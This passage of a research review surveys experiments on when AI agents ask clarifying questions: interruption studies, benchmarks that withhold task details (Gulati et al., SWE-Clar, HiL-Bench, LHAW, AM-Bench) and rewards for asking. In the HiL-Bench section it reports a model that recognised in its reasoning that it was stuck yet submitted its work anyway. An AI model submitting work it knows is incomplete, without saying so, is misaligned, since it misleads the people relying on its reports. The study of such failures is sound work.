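Players saved significantly more diplomats with the negotiated method than with any other. They dealt with the puzzles soonest when they appeared immediately, but McFarlane describes the advantage as slight. He concludes that negotiation is best overall, except where small delays in handling the interruption are critical. Players didn't neglect the puzzles much when they had control, since their average delay did not differ significantly from the delay under the mediated or scheduled method.

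The mediated method might do better with a less crude rule than counting the diplomats in the air. The experiment was also far more hectic than delegated work, with a puzzle every three or four seconds and no way to pause the game. The potter can often put down her brush, so an immediate question would probably do less harm to her work. With negotiation, a notice draws some of her attention even if she decides not to open it.

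McFarlane's methods concern when the person deals with a question. A question is blocking if the agent stops work until it gets an answer. The agent can still send a blocking question as a quiet notice, but any delay in the owner's reply then holds up the agent, and she may feel that she has to answer at once. The negotiated method works better with non-blocking questions, since she can finish what she is doing while the agent works on something else. The mediated method also suits non-blocking questions, because the agent would otherwise sit idle until the software found a good moment.

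If the assistant groups its questions at a checkpoint, the owner can plan her glazing around the interruption. Asking a list of questions upfront has a similar advantage, because she has not yet started on anything else.

McFarlane found no strong correlation between participants' performance and how they had rated their own skill and experience before playing. Asking people how well they cope with interruptions may therefore not be a reliable way to choose how to interrupt them.

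### Questions about work the person has handed over

The interrupting tasks in these experiments were self-contained, so players could match a shape and students could choose a headline without remembering anything from the day before. The potter, however, has to stop glazing and recall what she asked for on Monday, how the page works, and why it needs a refund rule. Resumption lag measures only how long she takes to return to glazing, so it leaves out the effort of recalling the delegated task before she can answer.

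An agent can reduce that effort by showing her the draft notice and explaining what depends on her choice, though a longer message takes longer to read. It can't give her similar help with the glazing.

The experiments also used questions with correct answers. The "supervisor" asked for facts or simple sums, and nobody had to choose a policy and then deal with its consequences. A person can make a careless decision just to end an interruption, and this would be scored as a success if only speed were measured.

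A question might be less disruptive if it concerns what the person is already doing. The office workers in California thought so. One manager called interruptions about his current work "interactions" because they helped him think, and called only those that made him switch to something else "disruptions". The email experiment doesn't confirm this. The emails were about human resources, but questions on that topic and questions about hot dogs showed no significant difference in their effect on time, stress or frustration. However, the human resources questions shared only a general topic with the emails and didn't help anyone answer them. Asking the owner about refunds while she is reading the draft returns notice would be much more closely related to what she is doing.

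If relevance does help, an agent with a non-blocking question could hold it until the owner opens the page to check on the work. She would already have the delegated task in mind and nothing else to abandon. But she might not look until after the answer is due, so the agent would still need a set time to notify her if she hasn't looked.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Their agents typically ran for between 15 seconds and several minutes, and they found it hard to predict how long a run would take. Ten said they often watched the agent work, which felt like wasted time, and eleven said they switched to another work task. Those who switched could get absorbed in the other task and lose the context they needed when they came back. Because an agent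 may finish, get stuck or ask for input at any moment, someone who leaves it running has to divide their attention between the agent and their other task.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation that lists decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests directions to explore. Sixteen people used an agent to prototype a web application or generate a video, with and without it. With the panel, they switched away less, felt their attention was less fragmented, and noticed choices their instructions had left open. They also reported a higher mental workload. Some of this came from thinking harder about the task, which they welcomed, but they also had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. This was hardest when a suggestion was too many steps ahead.

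That finding modestly supports asking later, since even a person who is free to answer may need extra effort to understand a choice that the work hasn't reached. However, the participants were waiting at their screens, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to the same suggestions in the middle of another job.

Product designers seem to have made little use of the older research. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, examined public material on five deployed coding agents. They found no documentation that any of them calculates a meaningful cost of interrupting the developer or treats staying silent as an explicit choice. They suggest estimating it from signals such as idle time, editing pace, the calendar and recently dismissed messages, but they haven't tested this. These signals all describe how busy the developer is. An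 agent with a question about refunds would also need to estimate how much thought the answer requires.

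## Experiments that vary when an agent receives its answer

An agent that holds its question until the potter has finished glazing avoids interrupting her, but it may build on a wrong guess in the meantime. A few recent experiments measure how much such a delay harms the agent's work. The experimenters take tasks with a known correct result, leave something out of the instructions, supply it at different points in the run, and count how often the agent still succeeds.

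### Supplying a missing detail partway through

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Agents call software tools to answer requests in MCP-Atlas, do simulated office work in TheAgentCompany, and repair real code in SWE-Bench Pro. Each version lacked one or more details, which were of four kinds:

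- goal: what to deliver, such as the file format
- input: where to find the data
- constraint: a rule or limit, such as a date range
- context: background knowledge.

Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions. In one condition it had full instructions, and in another it never received the missing detail. In the other five, it received the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the average number of actions the same model had taken with full instructions. Four models worked on MCP-Atlas and three on the other benchmarks, for a total of 6,048 runs.

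The agents in these runs could not ask questions. Instead, they received a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The experiment therefore measures how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of the information to fall as the agent committed itself to an approach. They express this as a bound:

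V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)).

Here V(0) is the gain from having the information at the start, V(t) is the gain from receiving it at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to t that depend on it. Suppose knowing the file format from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If three quarters of the actions so far depend on the format, learning it now can add at most 10 points.

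The bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. A coding agent can usually rewrite a file, so a late answer may be worth more than the bound allows. The researchers didn't measure C(t), but they used the idea to predict that information about a goal would lose value quickly, because a goal shapes nearly every action. They expected information about inputs to lose value more slowly, because it affects fewer steps and the agent may find the data on its own. They also predicted that a late constraint might do harm if it conflicted with finished work.

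The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Pairs | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
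| Context | 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| Constraint | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
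| Context | 12 | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

Timing mattered most for goals on MCP-Atlas. Of the 18 pairs, 14 succeeded when the information came at 10 per cent, 9 at 30 per cent and 7 at 70 per cent. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point comes after the first or second action. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON. They used the right format when the message asking for CSV came at 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90 per cent all three had already finished in the wrong format.

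Information about inputs lost value more slowly. An agent that didn't know which database table held the customer records could list the tables and find out. The researchers conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway through a run. The MCP-Atlas figures barely support that, since the difference between 36 and 33 per cent is about one pair. The SWE-Bench Pro results are better evidence. The success rate was 79 per cent when the information came at the halfway point and 63 per cent when it never came.

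### Late answers compared with no answer

The full results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that delaying any kind of clarification beyond the middle of a run makes the result worse than never asking. Of the 22 scores for information supplied 70 or 90 per cent of the way through a run, 6 are lower than the score with no information, 4 are equal and 12 are higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints always led to higher scores than no information.

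The six lower scores are weak evidence of harm. The largest drop, from 60 to 40 per cent for context on MCP-Atlas, reflects a single pair out of five. For information about inputs given at the latest point, the drop from 33 to 25 per cent reflects about two pairs, and the scores for goals hardly differ. Late information can still damage individual runs. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they rescaled their finished tables and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

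The SWE-Bench Pro results may understate the harm of late answers. Some of its tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived after the first action and none was really late. Agents also sometimes scored higher with a delayed detail than with full instructions. This was most likely chance, though a separate message may have been easier to notice than a phrase in a long request.

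On TheAgentCompany, agents with full instructions succeeded in at most 29 per cent of pairs, which left little room for timing to make a difference. Across the benchmarks, a delayed answer was significantly better than none only when the missing detail concerned a goal or constraint, was critical to success, and arrived by 30 per cent of the way through the run. With so few pairs, though, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that later answers are useless.

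Gulati and colleagues also found that different models' scores were correlated, and concluded that the best time to clarify depends mostly on the task. But the correlations were strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing had little effect, so they may only show that the models found the same tasks difficult.

Wasted work increased more consistently with delay. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions before the message rose from 0.7 at 10 per cent to 10.4 at 90 per cent. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share rose from zero to 22 per cent. These figures are upper limits because they count every action that didn't occur in the runs with full instructions, including useful exploration. A person may care about the rework even if the agent eventually succeeds, particularly if she is paying for its time.

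None of the five times corresponds to asking when the agent reaches the choice, because the first step that depends on the detail comes early in some tasks and late in others. The agents also didn't know a message was coming. An agent that has noticed an open choice can leave a gap for the answer or do other parts of the task first, as agents do in the models of waiting. The late messages in this experiment are therefore more like corrections from a user who has spotted a mistake than answers to a question the agent had postponed.

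### When models chose the time themselves

In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions of TheAgentCompany tasks with missing information, and this time they could ask a simulated user for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude 50 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages mainly show how much models can differ.

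Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task left something out, and the instructions had told the models that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, though the two models differ in many other ways.

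The paper also concludes that the models asked about goals too late. However, its recommendation to ask early is based mainly on results from MCP-Atlas. In the main experiment, information about goals didn't reliably help on TheAgentCompany at any of the five times it was provided, so asking later there may not have hurt the models' performance much.

### Questions before coding and questions throughout

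In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of working on larger jobs. They built 100 programming tasks from commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and some project files. A language model with the complete requirements played the client, and another model checked its replies before the agent saw them.

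In the main arrangement, the agent could read the files and question the client for any number of rounds, but had to finish asking before it wrote any code. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. Li and colleagues ran both with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, and also tested these models with no client and with the complete requirements. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 100, in which the software passed every acceptance test.

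| What the agent could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 |
| Answers at any time during the work | 26 | 13 |
| Answers before coding only | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements at the start | 75 | 71 |

The advantage of asking before coding is too large to attribute to chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked its questions before coding, and 7 succeeded only when it could ask throughout. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

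This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time could choose to ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' understanding of the job, so that they confused old assumptions with current requirements. The researchers tested understanding separately by having each agent answer questions about what the client wanted. Agents scored lower when they could ask throughout, with Luna at 59 per cent instead of 72 and Flash at 51 instead of 73. These results fit the suggested explanation, but a simpler one is that agents that could always ask later began coding too soon and asked too little.

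Both models were among the weakest of the nine in the main test, where all the agents had to ask their questions before coding. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks, but the researchers didn't test it or the other strong models with questions throughout the task. A model that keeps better track of changes might lose less by asking later, or even gain from it.

When the agents in the main test finished their early questioning, they typically had full information on only 34 to 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model, and had to infer or guess the rest. The researchers recommend that an agent settle the critical requirements before coding, then update its written record of them, its plan and its checks whenever a later answer changes an assumption.

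The Upwork conversations also show when real clients made their requirements known. Among conversations in which some requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69.2 per cent of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The messages don't show when coding began, and freelancers may have asked most of their questions at the start. The figure also doesn't show whether clients who answered early had already made up their minds or decided because someone asked.

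### Why models use late information badly

Language models often do worse when they receive instructions in pieces, even when they have no work to redo. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight parts and revealed the parts one at a time. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, became much less reliable even with only two parts.

Newer models still have this weakness. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single requests into conversations in which the user added details, corrected earlier ones and switched between related tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99 per cent, when it received the final request all at once, to 80.5 per cent after six such changes. On code repairs, its accuracy fell less, from 86 to 80 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86 to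 84. These results support the idea that agents confuse old and new information, but they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the conversations also contained false starts and other tasks.

Training can remove much of the performance loss that occurs when a request is spread over several messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to such a request as they would if they had received it all at once. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance.

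A model may also distrust a late correction. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted updates 10 to 90 per cent of the way through models' reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Later updates generally reduced accuracy more, by up to 60 per cent. In a common failure, which the researchers call self-doubt, the model questioned whether the correction was right and carried on with the original problem. When they added a short note in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, the drop disappeared on easier mathematics problems and shrank on harder mathematics and programming.

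The models in that experiment had taken no actions, so committed work, the explanation Gulati and colleagues give, doesn't fully explain why late information loses value. Some of the loss comes from how the model reads the message, and a designer can reduce it by changing the wording. However, most of the models were fairly small and had public weights, because the researchers needed to insert text into the reasoning.

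A test on web tasks suggests that some agents handle late information well. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a map service. They interrupted each run with an essential update, and based its timing on how long the agent had taken without the update.

| Time of the update | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
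|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| 80% | 57.0% | 42.4% |
| Never | 13.9% | 13.3% |

For both models, even the latest update was far better than none. Opus did better with later updates, while Sonnet did slightly worse. Zou and colleagues think stronger models can reuse work they have already done. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user named a different starting point. A successful run changed the starting point on the map and recalculated both travel times, while a failed run left the old one in place and reported the wrong difference.

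The researchers also conclude that weaker models do worse when updates come later, but their table appears to contain copying errors. Three of the four rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1, and one of Mistral's is identical to one of Qwen's. The conclusion may be right, but it needs a corrected table to support it.

### Answers that exist from the start

In all of these experiments, the correct answer exists before the run begins. Gulati and colleagues cut information from the task and restored it in their messages, and Zou and colleagues made sure that each request and its updates together matched the original. In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client's requirements never change. If the real client changed a requirement during the job, *SWE-Clar* uses the final version. On the first day, the simulated client may therefore give an answer that the real client reached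 only later.

These experiments test details the user knows but hasn't stated, such as the potter's currency, but not choices the user hasn't made yet, such as her refund rule. The chance that an early answer proves wrong, e in the formula given earlier, is zero by design. Answering also takes up nobody's time, and most of the missing details are needed. An early answer therefore has nearly every advantage, so the experiments can show how much harm a delay does but not whether waiting would have produced a better answer.

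Some simulated users seem to make up their minds as they go, although the researchers decided beforehand what each user would want. In Tack and colleagues' conversations, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York and then change this to Brooklyn, but the researchers chose Brooklyn first and invented the earlier request to lead up to it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shopper who starts with "I need something to keep him busy" and gradually becomes more specific, but the product the shopper is supposed to want, a toy excavator, is the same throughout.

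In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to simulating an undecided person. They point out that earlier simulators assume users have complete goals that they haven't stated. Their simulated user begins with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and can't ask for a cat until the assistant mentions or shows something close enough. An open question such as "what type of pet?" doesn't help this user get more specific, but examples can. When the researchers instructed two models to help users discover what they wanted, one mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and did worse than before. The other offered concrete options and did better.

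This supports showing the potter a draft returns notice rather than asking her for a refund policy in the abstract. It doesn't show when to do so, because the assistant could offer examples in its first message. The simulated user also has hidden preferences from the start and never abandons any of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may have no initial direction, in which case the assistant has more influence over what she ends up wanting.

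Simulators can also misrepresent when people reveal what they want. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, list "front-loading" among the faults that a good test of simulators should detect. A simulated user with this fault states requirements in its opening messages that would otherwise have come up during the work. In the real sessions they studied, people inspected what the agent had made before accepting it or asking for changes. A simulator that leaves out this inspection will make questions at the start look more productive than they would be with real users.

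An experiment on undecided choices would need participants who have to live with their decisions. The experimenter could randomly assign half of a group of shop owners to choose a refund rule before the work begins, and the other half to choose after seeing a draft of the page. The experimenter could then count how many in each group change the rule over the following months and ask the owners whether they are satisfied with it. This would give an estimate of e for a real choice, and might also reveal early decisions that people regret but never change.

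## Tests of whether agents notice an open choice and ask about it

An agent can ask at a good time only if it notices the choice while the answer can still help. If the pottery seller's agent writes "store credit" into the returns notice without noticing that it has made a choice, it won't ask about refunds at the start or when it reaches the notice. Several benchmarks now test whether agents notice open choices by leaving gaps in a task and recording whether the agent asks about them.

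### Creating gaps and scoring the response

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the removal of details from tasks that agents can already do. A language model splits the instructions into separate pieces of information and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could infer it). The program ranks the pieces by

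criticality × (1 − guessability)

and deletes one or two. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the detail was critical. If they always reach the right result, they can evidently infer it, and a question about it would be needless. The researchers discard any version that has become a different but complete task, such as "Find me all users" without the original age range. The final set has 285 versions of tasks, from the same three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used.

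Agents can have more trouble with a vague phrase in place of a detail than with a missing detail. An agent that reads "the file" may assume it knows which file, but it is more likely to ask when the instruction is missing.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people write three to five "blockers" into each of 300 coding and database tasks. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The researchers kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without help and at least one model usually solved it when given the answers to all its blockers.

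To tell questions from lucky guesses, HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the solutions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asks about. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of them has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent. An agent that asks one question, which finds a blocker, and guesses the rest scores 33 per cent. A question counts the same in this score whether the agent asks it before writing any code or after building on a wrong guess.

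Ask-F1 also gives no credit to an agent that makes an assumption and tells the user, which is a form of choosing and reporting. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents, sorts responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

### How often agents ask when they can

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early test, used GPT-4o to shorten 500 software bug reports. Agents received the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user they could question as they worked. They rarely asked this user anything unless the prompt required it, so the researchers made asking compulsory. The agents then solved up to 74 per cent more tasks than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89 per cent of what it achieved with full reports.

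Some agents didn't use the answers they got. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, sometimes asked which files needed changing, then searched for them anyway after being told. In a separate test of whether models could tell vague reports from complete ones, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 did well, with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. All of these models are now long out of date.

In LHAW, agents could ask questions at any point but didn't have to. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment. The table shows three of the five models, all from late 2025. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

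| Benchmark | Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved when it couldn't ask | Solved when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 34% | 40% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
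| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

How often a model asked questions depended heavily on the type of work. Sonnet asked in most runs on the first two benchmarks but rarely when repairing code. Asking more questions didn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet, but both gained 32 points.

How often agents ask also depends on the set-up. On TheAgentCompany tasks, all three models asked far more often in the tests by Pu, Lee and colleagues than in the free sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran. Pu, Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt, using Sonnet on MCP-Atlas. Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described the user as a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details, and 266 when it said the user was waiting to answer. Being able to ask raised the average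 score for partial progress by 16.7 points with the executive and 25.6 with the waiting user. A designer can therefore change how readily an agent interrupts people by changing the prompt, without retraining the agent.

The researchers had a language model look for seven kinds of fault in the runs where agents asked something. The most common was poor wording, especially packing several questions into one. Bad timing was the rarest, affecting at most 4 per cent of any model's runs. That low rate is weak evidence that agents time their questions well, because it leaves out the runs in which an agent never noticed the gap.

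### Gaps that appear only during the work

HiL-Bench also lets agents ask at any time, but they can find most of its blockers only by exploring. To confirm this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the tools for inspecting or querying the database. It asked about 11 per cent of the blockers, compared with 61 per cent when it had the tools. Contradictions were the least affected, probably because they were often visible in the instructions.

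A test that allows questions only before the agent has looked at anything would therefore miss most of these gaps. But an agent can explore first and ask before it changes anything. In *SWE-Clar*, for example, agents could read the project files before they had to finish asking. An agent working this way could discover that nothing in the database defines a quick pit stop. The HiL-Bench check took away both reading and running queries, so it doesn't show how many blockers an agent could find by reading alone.

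Some gaps arise from the agent's own work, so it can't find them by reading beforehand. A careful agent might foresee two customers trying to buy the last blue bowl at once if the shop already had code for reserving stock. If the agent has to write that code itself, it may discover the problem only when it tests two simultaneous purchases. A test that allows questions only before building begins can't measure whether an agent would stop and ask at that point.

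Even without exploration, an agent's first reply is a poor guide to how well it asks over a conversation. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed information from short programming problems and scored both the agent's first reply and a longer conversation. GPT5-Coder identified 66 per cent of the missing technical requirements in its first reply and cleared up 95 per cent over the conversation. Across eleven agents, first-reply and conversation scores were only weakly correlated (0.32).

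The April 2026 results on HiL-Bench were poor. The table gives percentages, again counting a task as solved if one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| | Coding | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
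| | Coding | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| | Coding | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If it has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of four blockers, independently, it finds all four only 13 per cent of the time. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs is 34 per cent, close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on the database tasks.

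Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents miss more gaps in coding because they know many common solutions and confidently pick one. Agents that noticed a gap didn't always ask about it. In 45 per cent of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The ranking doesn't state what the scores measure, but their margins of error are consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks solved. The scores may not be directly comparable with the April results, since Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the ranking but 24 in the text beside it. Still, if the blockers are as hard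 to guess as their designers intended, the leading models must now ask about all of them in most tasks. The ranking doesn't show how many needless questions they ask.

Agents still do better at fully specified tasks than at asking for missing information. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon solve about 99 per cent of the fully specified tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, according to Scale Labs, but score 57 and 62 on HiL-Bench. The comparison is rough, since half of the HiL-Bench tasks involve databases and the agents ran in different software.

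### Missing rules that nothing brings to light

An agent will probably get stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish a task and break a rule it doesn't know about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with 48 tasks. Each task had six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

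The agents could ask at any point, but nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task:

estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F.

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the system's success rate when it gets complete instructions. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and obeys all the constraints, including any it was never told about.

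| Instructions | Completed (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
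| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When a constraint was missing, agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraint. They seldom asked about it, so even perfect replies to their questions would have raised success to only about 3 per cent. A real user might be just as unhappy with the result, although expecting an agent to obey a rule it has never seen is somewhat unfair. The potter's refund rule is a similar case, because the page will work whichever rule the agent writes.

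The estimates are probably too high because they assume that one question gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as if it had known everything from the start. AM-Bench also scores a question the same whether the agent asks it before or after breaking a rule, so it doesn't measure whether agents ask in time.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. Some of what looks like a model's judgment about when to ask may therefore come from the harness.

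### Separating detection from the work

One way to improve asking is to have a separate agent look for gaps in the instructions. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague versions of coding tasks. The system with separate agents solved 69.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that both looked for gaps and wrote the code. It also asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The gain came from reorganising an existing model's work, without rewarding the model for its questions or their timing.

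In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a single agent rates its uncertainty about the request at every step, before it proposes an action, and separately rates its confidence in that action. If its uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold, the agent asks instead of acting. It can therefore catch a gap in the request just before the step that depends on the missing information. However, this method relies on the agent's own ratings, and Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to success.

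Another approach is to generate several solutions and ask a question if they differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows that this can miss gaps in the instructions, because coding models sometimes settle on the same wrong reading every time. If all ten drafts of the potter's page offer store credit, for example, comparing them won't reveal that the choice was open. In the paper's tests, asking questions still raised the share of correct programs from 36.4 to 46.8 per cent after one round, and to 51.3 per cent after about four.

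### Rewards for asking

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions by rewarding it for good ones. In Trinh and colleagues' training experiment, the agent earned 0.3 points for a question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned the fraction of all blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding one is therefore worth 0.55 points, and asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of hitting a new blocker, so the penalty does little to discourage needless questions.

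The training improved precision and recall in a model with 32 billion parameters, and the model solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding, and training on coding helped with database tasks, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But the reward for asking was 0.3 points no matter when the model asked.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model, CLARITI, to ask all its questions before a coding agent starts. They first removed different kinds of information from software fault reports and measured how this affected 700 attempts at repair. Error messages and similar evidence of the fault seemed to matter most, although the differences between categories were uncertain. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on example questions, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward made up of four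 scores:

1. the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report
2. the share that are neither generic nor repetitive
3. the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the answer is in the full report
4. the average importance of the information requested.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that falls short on one earns nothing and isn't scored on the next. On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent solved 22.4 per cent without questions and 41.6 per cent with the full report. With CLARITI it solved 36.8 per cent, using an average of 3.0 questions. GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached 35.6 per cent with an average of 5.1 questions. Without the third score in training, success fell to 24.4 per cent, so questions that users can't answer were almost useless. CLARITI can choose to ask nothing but can't choose to ask later, and its reward depends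 only on the content of the questions.

Both rewards discourage questions that have no stored answer. An agent trained this way would learn to ask the potter about her currency but not about refunds, because a question about something she hasn't decided scores the same as an irrelevant one. Training it to raise undecided choices would require a different reward.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, came closer to rewarding the moment of asking. During training, they stop an interaction at some point and continue it several times in two ways. In some continuations, the agent first asks a particular question and gets an answer from a simulated user. In the others, it carries on as it normally would. The value of question z after history h is

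value(h, z) = average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

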